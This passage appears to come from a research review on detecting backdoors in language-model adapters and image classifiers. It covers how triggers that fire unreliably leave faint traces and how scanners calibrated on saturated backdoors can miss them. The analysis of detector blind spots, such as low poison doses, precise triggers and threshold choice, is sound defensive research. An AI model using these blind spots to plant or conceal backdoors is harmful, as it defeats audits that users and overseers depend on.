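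If a backdoor needs several steps, training could instil one fully and another only partly. Lasnier and colleagues found that these models detect the phrase within the first quarter of their layers, so a partly trained version might detect it well but lose the signal before the output, making it an ignored signal. Nobody seems to have looked for one in a weaker version of these models, so this is still only a plausible guess.

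Khilar reports an extreme case of a trace without a behaviour. One small Qwen model lost its backdoor entirely during further training, yet a trigger token still ranked first among about 152,000 vocabulary tokens when scored from the weights. In other models, where the backdoor worked, Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, and the trigger still fired 97% of the time. These weights evidently hold a by-product of learning the trigger, which can survive when the mechanism fails. A readable trace in a model whose trigger fires 10% of the time might also be such a by-product.

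Researchers who don't know the trigger have a further difficulty, because they can't label the prompts that contain it. Principal component analysis, which needs no labels, finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), it separated triggered prompts from the others when the set included 313 triggered prompts but not when it included 10. The study varied the number of triggered prompts, not the dose of poison, but a weak trigger would have a similar effect. If a share f of prompts carries a signal of size m, the signal adds f(1 − f)m² to the variance along its direction. With the trigger in half of the prompts, a saturated backdoor (m = 5) adds 6.25. The patchy signal adds 0.8 and the faint one about 0.6, which ordinary differences in subject matter could hide.

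### Traces when the training data change

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* varied training data more carefully than any other study, although its models had no triggers. The researchers measured how readable a trace was by decoding the average change in activations into the 20 tokens it most strongly suggested. Between 20% and 80% of those tokens related to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the model and the kind of training.

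The researchers had trained many of the models on invented documents that state false facts. When they used fewer documents for two of these facts in Qwen3 1.7B, the model absorbed the facts less well and the trace was fainter. If triggers follow the same pattern, a backdoor that is weak because the model saw few training examples of it will also have a weak trace.

Other experiments in the study show that dose alone can't predict how visible the trace will be. The researchers kept the number of false documents at 40,000 and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples substantially reduced the trace in all three models tested. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace fell to the level of an unrelated baseline, and that model also absorbed the false facts less well. The other two models lost less of what they had learned. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, AI agents that tried to work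 out the subject of the training from the traces scored an average of no more than 2 out of 5 in any setting.

A model's behaviour doesn't predict how clear its internal trace is either. The researchers retrained models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with and without ordinary chat data mixed in. The chat data made the trace considerably fainter, though still detectable, and only slightly changed how often the models gave misaligned answers. The kind of advice affected that rate much more.

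To find out whether the trace does anything, the researchers replaced only the part of each activation that lies along the trace direction δ with the original model's value:

h_new = P·h_original + (I − P)·h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

This swap made the false documents harder for the fine-tuned models to predict, while swapping along comparison directions had almost no effect. The trace therefore helps the model fit its training data. The effect was roughly half as large in models trained with two ordinary samples for every false document. These models had trained for three times as many steps, which should if anything have made the swap more disruptive, so the mixing seems to have weakened the trace.

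Mixing in clean data does not necessarily hide backdoors in the same way. Every training document in this study shared a theme, so the model could do slightly better by always favouring that theme. Training on ordinary text penalises this, but it need not penalise a response to a trigger that ordinary text never contains. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the right clean data made the trigger far *more* effective. Clean data might therefore remove a general shift while sharpening the trigger direction. Consistent with this, when their digit classifier was trained without clean examples, it misread most digits from 0 to 4 even when they had no patch.

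*HalluProbe* (2026) varied the poison rate for six backdoor attacks on a model that handles both images and text. Its detection accuracy and the triggers' firing rate both rose quickly at low poison rates, then levelled off over the same range. This is consistent with the trace and the behaviour growing together, but the method relies on the model's hallucinations, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence about the activations. The trace may not grow steadily either, because in the theory by Flynn and colleagues, more poison can reduce a classifier's alignment with a strong trigger.

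### A direct test

No published study appears to have tracked a trigger direction in a language model across the doses at which the trigger is unreliable, or across training checkpoints as it becomes reliable. Lelle's prompt-labelling model is a good candidate for this experiment because it is small and its trigger becomes reliable over a narrow, known range of doses. Training five models at each of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 poisoned examples would take only 30 short runs. The models with no poison would share the others' clean data and seeds, so they would be proper controls.

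Each model would then process the same requests with the exact trigger, with a look-alike and with no added phrase. Because the model answers with a label, the experimenter can read the probability of the wrong label directly for every request instead of estimating it from samples. The experimenter would use half of the requests to find the trigger direction and the other half to test it, so that a probe with thousands of adjustable weights couldn't succeed by memorising.

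Plotting the scores of the triggered requests would show whether the signal is weak in all of them, which gives one peak, or present in only some, which gives two. If the scores are as high as in a saturated model but don't predict which requests set off the backdoor, later layers are not using the signal. If the unpoisoned models separate the exact trigger from the look-alike just as well, the poison has produced only a general shift.

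It would also help to take the direction from a model trained on 50 poisoned examples and apply it to one trained on 15. If it works there but has a weaker effect, both models represent the trigger the same way, but the second does so less strongly. If it fails while the second model's own direction works, the two models represent the trigger differently, and a detector built on the first could miss the second however sensitive it was. The same comparison could include a model that fired every time until clean training reduced its rate to 50%, and one whose rate never rose above 50%. Their firing rates would match, so any difference between their traces would have to come from their histories.

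Lelle used 60 test requests. At a firing rate of 6.7%, the backdoor would fire on only four of them, and an AUC of 0.84 between fired and unfired requests would have a standard error of about 0.13, making it hard to distinguish from 0.6. With 1,000 requests, the backdoor would fire on about 67, and the standard error would be about 0.03.

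## Whether detectors miss weak backdoors

A model scanner gives a model a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. There is a simple argument that scanners will miss weak backdoors:

1. Researchers calibrate scanners on saturated backdoors.
2. The stronger a backdoor is, the higher its score.
3. The threshold therefore ends up between the scores of clean models and those of models with saturated backdoors.
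4. Some weak backdoors score below the threshold, so the scanner misses them.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. It uses the same bell curves as the earlier example about German answers, but with one score per model instead of one per prompt. Clean models score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Backdoored models score higher by an amount called the strength, which is 5 for a saturated backdoor. The threshold is 2.5, halfway between the averages for clean models and saturated backdoors, so 0.6% of clean models cause false alarms.

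| Strength | Share of backdoored models detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0.86 |

The scanner misses about five in six of the weakest backdoors, yet its AUC on them is a respectable 0.86, so reporting only AUC can hide the problem. Moving the threshold helps only partly. At a threshold of 1, the scanner would catch 69% of the weakest backdoors but also flag 16% of clean models. Better calibration can find a better compromise between missed backdoors and false alarms, but it can't eliminate both because the scores of clean and weakly backdoored models overlap.

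A backdoor's "strength" can mean how often its trigger works or how strong a trace it leaves in the model's weights, activations or outputs. Scanners measure the trace, so the argument that they miss weak backdoors applies to unreliable triggers only if those triggers also leave weak traces.

### How scanners reach a score

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works for a text classifier. The tester picks a label that an attacker might want, adds a candidate trigger to clean examples with other labels, and adjusts the trigger to minimise the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the chosen label. Words can't change by small amounts, so the search adjusts the lists of numbers that represent them. The tester repeats this for every label.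 A low final average, or a reconstructed trigger that changes the label of most examples, suggests a backdoor.

A partially learned trigger is harder for this kind of search to recognise if it fails completely on some prompts than if it is equally weak on all of them, because the average of −ln p is higher. This is true even if the search finds exactly the right words. If a trigger gives the chosen label a probability p of 40% on every example, the average of −ln p is 0.92. If it gives 98% on two examples in five and 1% on the rest, the average probability is still about 40%, but the average of −ln p is 2.8.

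For each class in an image classifier, a well-known detector, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures to that class. MMBD, a newer detector, looks for an input that makes the model prefer the class over the runner-up by the largest margin. Both then compare the classes within that model. If one class needs a far smaller patch or reaches a far larger margin than the rest, the detector reports a backdoor that targets that class. These methods don't need examples of backdoored models, so saturated backdoors affect them only through how researchers design them and choose the cut-off.

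Weight classifiers need examples. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calibrates one on 400 clean and 100 poisoned LoRA adapters, the small sets of added matrices that LoRA training produces. The classifier computes five statistics on the change to each of four attention matrices in one layer. One statistic measures how far the change is concentrated in a single direction. If a change acts along three directions with strengths 8, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 80% of the total, while for strengths 4, 3 and 3 it accounts for 40%. A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a score from 0 to 1.

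To set the threshold, they use adapters that they held back when fitting the regression. If every poisoned adapter scores above every clean one, the threshold is

τ = s_clean + ¼(s_poisoned − s_clean),

where s_clean is the highest clean score and s_poisoned is the lowest poisoned one. With scores of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the threshold would be 0.35. This is the calibration that the argument describes, although the threshold sits closer to the clean models than to the poisoned ones, which leaves some room for weaker backdoors.

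A behavioural test battery runs the model on a fixed list of possible trigger phrases. Lelle puts each of 21 phrases in front of prompts that the model should label as attempted hijackings, and records how often each phrase makes the model label them harmless. The two scores are the average of these rates and the gap between the highest rate and the average, which is large when a single phrase works much better than the rest.

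### What researchers calibrate on

The evidence mostly supports the claim that researchers work mainly with reliable backdoors. Yan and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks train their backdoored models with default settings, chosen to make backdoors effective and training efficient. TrojAI, a US competition in backdoor detection, generated 420 language models in this way, with poison fractions from 1% to 10%. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger from knowledge of the behaviour alone. They succeeded on three simple backdoors, which fired on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts. Their methods failed in more realistic settings, but those settings differed in many other ways, so we can infer little about weak triggers from the failure.

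Some researchers exclude unreliable triggers on purpose. *RPP* (2026) presents a method that is mathematically guaranteed to detect a poisoned example if its trigger is larger than a certain size. Keeping a high firing rate was difficult with smaller triggers, and *RPP* argues that defences are unnecessary in practice once the rate is below 50%. That cutoff might be acceptable for a spam filter, but a sticker that made a car misread 40% of the stop signs it was placed on would be dangerous.

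A detector's decision rule can also exclude triggers directly, just because they are weak. The clearest case is UNICORN, a trigger-inversion detector for images, which classifies a model as clean if no reconstructed trigger works on more than 90% of pictures. Even if it perfectly reconstructed a trigger that fires 40% of the time, it would report no backdoor unless the search also found a more effective variant.

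### Less poison, same firing rate

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested detectors on image classifiers trained with just enough poisoned data for the backdoor to fire around 90% of the time or more. For each kind of backdoor, they trained ten models and ran every detector five times on each. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the correct target class.

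The original paper on UNICORN, a trigger-inversion detector, had reported a detection rate of 95% when 5% of the training images were poisoned, using a small patch as the trigger on CIFAR-10. When 0.1% were poisoned, or 50 of the 50,000 images, the rate was 54%. The rate for BTI-DBF, another trigger-inversion detector, fell from 100% to 72%.

Three problems weaken these figures as evidence for the argument. The higher rates come from other papers that used their own models, so the poison fraction isn't the only difference. UNICORN also wrongly flagged 48% of clean models, which makes its 54% detection rate nearly uninformative. BTI-DBF flagged every clean model. It never fails to flag a backdoored model either, and its 72% measures only how often it identified the right class.

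The backdoor in these tests was reliable. With 0.1% poison, the trigger fired on 99.92% of pictures. The results show that a reliable backdoor can be hard to detect when the model learned it from little poison, but they are not evidence about triggers that fire half the time.

Yang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, testing MMBD on four other triggers at a poisoning rate of 1% or 5% and again at 10%. The detection rate rose for all four, from 90% to 98% for the easiest to detect and from 0% to 66% for the hardest. The hardest one had already fired on 99.6% of pictures at the lower poisoning rate, so the extra poison made the backdoor much easier to detect but could hardly make it fire more often.

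Across the eight kinds of trigger in the main CIFAR-10 test, the firing rate is almost uncorrelated with MMBD's detection rate (about −0.08). These triggers are all fairly reliable, with firing rates from 84% to 100%, and they differ in many ways, so a relationship could still exist over a wider range.

More poison doesn't always make a backdoor easier to detect. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two methods that use a model's activations to find poisoned examples. On a set of chest X-rays, the combination had an AUC of at least 0.996 at every poison fraction tested. On CIFAR-10, it had a blind spot when the trigger fired 97.2% of the time, the same rate as at the 10% poison fraction. One possible reason is that such methods look for a small unusual group within each class. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 pictures,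 as many as a whole class, so poisoned pictures with one shared label would not be a small group.

### Removing what a class looks like anyway

Yang and colleagues propose class subspace orthogonalization to make faint backdoor traces easier to detect. Detectors such as MMBD look for a class with an unusually extreme score, but some classes score high simply because they are easy to recognise. Each class's score comes from its own features, and the trigger adds to the score of the target class only. If the detector can remove the contribution of each class's own features, only the trigger's contribution remains.

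For example, suppose a linear classifier has two features. The first describes what members of a class normally look like, and the second responds to the trigger. A clean but very distinctive class has weights (5, 0), and the target class has weights (3, 2). Suppose the detector scores each class by the highest total that any input of length 1 can produce, which equals the length of the class's weight vector. The clean class then scores 5 and the target class √13, or about 3.6, so the detector would flag the wrong class. If the detector uses only inputs at right angles to each class's normal features, the scores become 0 and 2. Even a target class with a trigger weight of 0.5 would then stand out, scoring 0.5 against the clean class's 0.

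Real networks are less tidy because classes share features, so the method discourages overlap instead of forbidding it. From ten clean pictures per class, it learns which internal features are enough to recognise the class and are also necessary for doing so. The detector then searches for an input z that minimises

−margin(z) + λ·C(z),

where C(z) is the average similarity between the features of z and the class's own features, with negative similarities counted as zero. A larger λ pushes the search further away from what the class normally looks like.

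This table gives results for the small patch at a 0.1% poisoning rate. One version of the backdoor works on pictures of every class and fires 99.9% of the time. The other is meant to work on only one class and fires on 92.2% of pictures from that class.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Every-class backdoor found | One-class backdoor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | 80% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 72% | 84% |
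| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 94% |
| Neural Cleanse with orthogonalization | 30% | 100% | 90% |
| MMBD | 14% | 82% | 66% |
| MMBD with orthogonalization | 4% | 92% | 96% |

The change substantially improved MMBD, which now finds more backdoors and raises fewer false alarms. It helped Neural Cleanse less, which was already finding at least 90% of both versions. Neural Cleanse is older than UNICORN and BTI-DBF, and its high detection rate shows that using little poisoned data doesn't defeat detectors in general. Differences of a few points mean little with only ten models per group. UNICORN, BTI-DBF and Neural Cleanse all found the *less* reliable backdoor more often, which is further evidence that the firing rate doesn't drive these results.

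Orthogonalization should in principle also help with unreliable triggers, if they leave a faint trace in a direction of their own. Yang and colleagues didn't test unreliable triggers, because they chose each dose to give a high firing rate. The method also requires a short list of classes to compare, and there is no such list for a language model that might switch to German, write insecure code or do something nobody has thought of.

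### Thirty partly poisoned adapters

Lelle's study of LoRA adapters is the most direct evidence on unreliable triggers because it measures detection across a range of firing rates. Its findings seem to support opposite conclusions. Lelle says the test battery catches saturated backdoors reliably but is unreliable in the transition zone. Yet Lelle also reports perfect separation of 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones, and all 30 came from the sweep of 15 to 24 poisoned examples, where average firing rates range from about 31% to 94%.

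Both statements are true because they describe different lists of phrases. The full list of 21 contains the real trigger and five phrases that closely resemble it. A second list leaves out the trigger but keeps the five similar phrases. Either list was enough to separate all 30 poisoned adapters from the clean ones. With a third list, which leaves out both the trigger and the similar phrases, the gap score missed 5 of the 30 and the average score missed 4 at a threshold that flags no clean adapter.

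All the missed adapters had trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. The study had 15 adapters in that range, and the gap score caught 10 of them. Six adapters escaped at least one of the two scores, but only three escaped both.

This table shows the gap score for six single adapters. The thresholds are 0.025 with the similar phrases and 0.028 without them.

| Poisoned examples | Firing rate | Gap, similar phrases included | Gap, no similar phrases |
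|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 15 | 25% | 0.222 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.448 | 0.054 |
| 25 | 100% | 0.718 | 0.318 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.711 | 0.277 |

When the list includes similar phrases, the score rises with the firing rate and then levels off, as assumed in the argument. But even the weakest working backdoor scores nearly nine times the threshold. The threshold is low because Lelle set it at the highest score of any clean adapter, without using the poisoned ones. With Lelle's earlier, hand-picked threshold of 0.10, the detector would have caught only about 80% of the 30 adapters, so the choice of threshold can strongly affect whether weak backdoors are detected.

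Four clean adapters give weak support for such a low threshold. A fifth from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring highest and setting off a false alarm. The scores are also coarse, because each phrase ran on only 60 prompts. One extra mistake by the model raises a phrase's rate by 0.017, so two mistakes on the same phrase can be enough to pass a threshold of 0.025.

### A precise trigger can be harder to find than a weak one

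Without phrases similar to the trigger, the battery can find a backdoor only if other phrases also set it off to some extent. In the saturated adapters, a few loosely related phrases worked on roughly 17% to 38% of prompts and together produced nearly all of the remaining signal. The adapters with 15 or 20 poisoned examples responded less to such phrases, so the battery had less to detect. The battery is therefore detecting how imprecise the trigger is, which in these adapters happens to increase with the firing rate.

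Two further experiments by Lelle separate the two properties. In the first, three adapters learned a longer trigger phrase that fired on 67% to 90% of prompts and hardly spread beyond close variants. With those variants off the list, the three adapters had gap scores of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter scored 0.029. The average score did a little better, flagging two of the three. The third, whose trigger fired on 90% of prompts, was exactly at the threshold.

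In the second experiment, Lelle trained a small Llama model on the original trigger. One run produced an adapter that fired on only 30% of prompts, as weak as any in the transition zone. But this model had learned to respond to the trigger's common first word, and many phrases on the reduced list began with that word. The adapter's gap score was 0.173, about six times the threshold. The battery therefore detected this imprecise trigger, even though it had difficulty detecting a precise one that fired 90% of the time.

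Searching beyond a fixed list can turn up many tokens that work as well as the planted trigger. In a summary of their ToxScreen work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report testing 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers on backdoored models. The planted trigger usually had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model the planted trigger ranked near the middle. A trigger that works only 40% of the time may therefore be harder to distinguish from other tokens than one that works 95% of the time.

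Searches that follow the model's gradients also found working jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A scan that also measures how sharply a token interferes with the weights involved in refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Hughes and colleagues also conclude that directions in a model's activations don't help recover the trigger, even when the tester knows the direction for the behaviour. However, recovering a trigger is harder than detecting that a model may have a backdoor, and a model that so many random tokens can jailbreak already looks suspicious.

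### Scores that don't follow the firing rate

Lelle also built a scanner that doesn't run the model. It measures the size of the change in each of the 196 matrices that the adapter modifies, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and uses the standard deviation of those sizes as its score. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this score separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones, including the six that the reduced phrase list had trouble with.

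The detector seems less suited to finding weak backdoors when its scores are compared with the adapters' behavior. Clean adapters scored from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴.

| Poisoned examples | Typical firing rate | Weight score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 31% | 1.079 |
| 20 | 73% | 1.085 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 |

The adapters with 5 and 10 poisoned examples have no working backdoor, but they score higher than those with 15 and 20, which do. All of them score above the clean range. Most rows come from a single training run, so the order may be partly chance. Still, the score seems to depend on whether an adapter was trained on poisoned data, not on whether the trigger works. It might even rise with a few contradictory labels of any kind. Testing an adapter trained on some mislabelled examples without the trigger would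 help to check this.

A detector that flags the adapter whose training data included five poisoned examples raises a false alarm if the user wants to know whether the adapter will misbehave today, but the alarm is correct and useful if the user wants to know whether anybody tampered with the training data, or plans to train the model further.

The weight score failed on the larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The score's AUC fell to 0.645, and 11 of 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. Most of these backdoors were not weak, since the adapters trained on ten or more poisoned examples fired on at least 75% of prompts. Poison shifted the average score by about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations in the smaller model. The random seed affected the score more than the amount of poison did.

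Studies disagree about which measure of the weight change best reveals a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano's classifier perfectly separated 50 clean adapters from 50 poisoned ones in each of three model families. Measures of how concentrated the change is were among its better statistics, and the overall size of the change was the weakest. Lelle found the reverse, that size worked very well and concentration was close to chance. The two studies used similar poison fractions (1% to 5% in one, roughly 3% to 4% in the other) but measured different matrices and trained on different tasks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took their test adapters from the same range of poison fractions as their calibration set, so the perfect result doesn't show how the classifier would do on weaker backdoors.

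Yan and colleagues provide the most general evidence that detection scores do not rise steadily with a backdoor's strength. They found that detection depends on how intensely a model was trained on the poisoned data, and that both stronger and weaker training often made a backdoor harder to detect. A scanner may therefore work best on backdoors like those its designers had in mind, and less well on stronger or weaker ones. Similarly, an activation classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on one backdoor and applied to others did equally badly on a weak trigger and a fairly reliable one.

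### False alarms from a different training recipe

Khilar's token scores, which compare a suspect model's weight changes with those of clean fine-tunes, can also flag a whole model. A model's score is its highest token score, and the threshold is the highest score among clean models held out to set it. This method flagged every backdoored model in the study, but the clean models had all followed the same training recipe. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of them scored about 5% above the threshold, so they would be wrongly flagged.

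A model that changed less can look more suspicious, probably because the scanner subtracts a clean reference fine-tune from the suspect. This cancels the changes that all fine-tunes of the same base model share, but only if those changes are the same size in both models. For example, if the shared change has size 10 in the reference but only 2.5 in the suspect, because the suspect trained at a quarter of the learning rate, a difference of 7.5 remains and can look like a backdoor.

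Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical clean size before the subtraction. This reduced false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the scanner still flagged every backdoored model in that test. It also lowered the excessive score of a backdoored model trained at twice the usual rate, from 23 times the threshold to 11 times. Lelle found a similar problem with adapter rank. A weight threshold set at rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32.

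The obvious response to false alarms of this kind is to raise the threshold, which makes weak backdoors harder to catch. Rescaling makes the clean scores less spread out, so the threshold doesn't have to rise. In the invented example, halving the spread of all the scores would let the threshold drop from 2.5 to 1.25 with the same false alarm rate of 0.6%, and detection of the weakest backdoors would rise from 16% to 69%.

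Khilar's working backdoors fire nearly every time, so the study doesn't show how well the scanner would detect weak ones, though its scores give some indication. Every backdoored version of the main model scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, but the lowest-scoring backdoored version of Qwen2.5-0.5B reached only 1.34 times. If the score falls in proportion to the trace, a trace about a quarter weaker would put that version below the threshold. The Qwen threshold is also based on a single held-out clean model.

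### Calibrating and testing on weak backdoors

Yan and colleagues suggest using models trained on the poison with varying intensity to fit weight classifiers and to set the decision rules of trigger-inversion detectors. For unreliable triggers, it would make sense to group these models by measured firing rate as well as by dose. Training runs with the same number of poisoned examples can produce widely different firing rates, so grouping by dose alone would mix weak backdoors with nearly saturated ones. Adapters that trained on poison but never show the behaviour need their own group, and researchers should decide beforehand whether an alarm on one of them counts as correct.

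The clean models should also vary in learning rate, rank and seed, and there should be many more of them than in the studies so far. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of clean models cause a false alarm, a researcher would have to test about 300 and see no alarms. For backdoored models, 20 in each band of firing rates would be a reasonable start. If a scanner caught all 20 in a band, its true miss rate there would probably be below 14%. Training this many models is feasible with small LoRA adapters, which take little compute.

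Researchers could then plot the detection rate against the firing rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. *HalluProbe* already plots detection accuracy alongside the firing rate, but it measures that accuracy only on poisoned models, so the plot can't show how many clean models the detector would flag at the same setting. A plot for language models should also state how precise each trigger is, since Lelle's results suggest that precision can matter more than reliability.

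Operators who calibrate a scanner on backdoors of graded strengths would still have to choose how many false alarms to accept. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 adapters, 100 of which have backdoors, split evenly among the three strengths in the invented example. At a threshold of 2.5, the scanner catches about 61 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 61 clean adapters. At 1.5, it catches about 81 but wrongly flags about 660. The lower threshold is practical if a second, more demanding test can clear most of the flagged adapters. That test should look for a different kind of trace, as Lelle's phrase battery does after a scan of the weights, because a second scan of the same weights would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.
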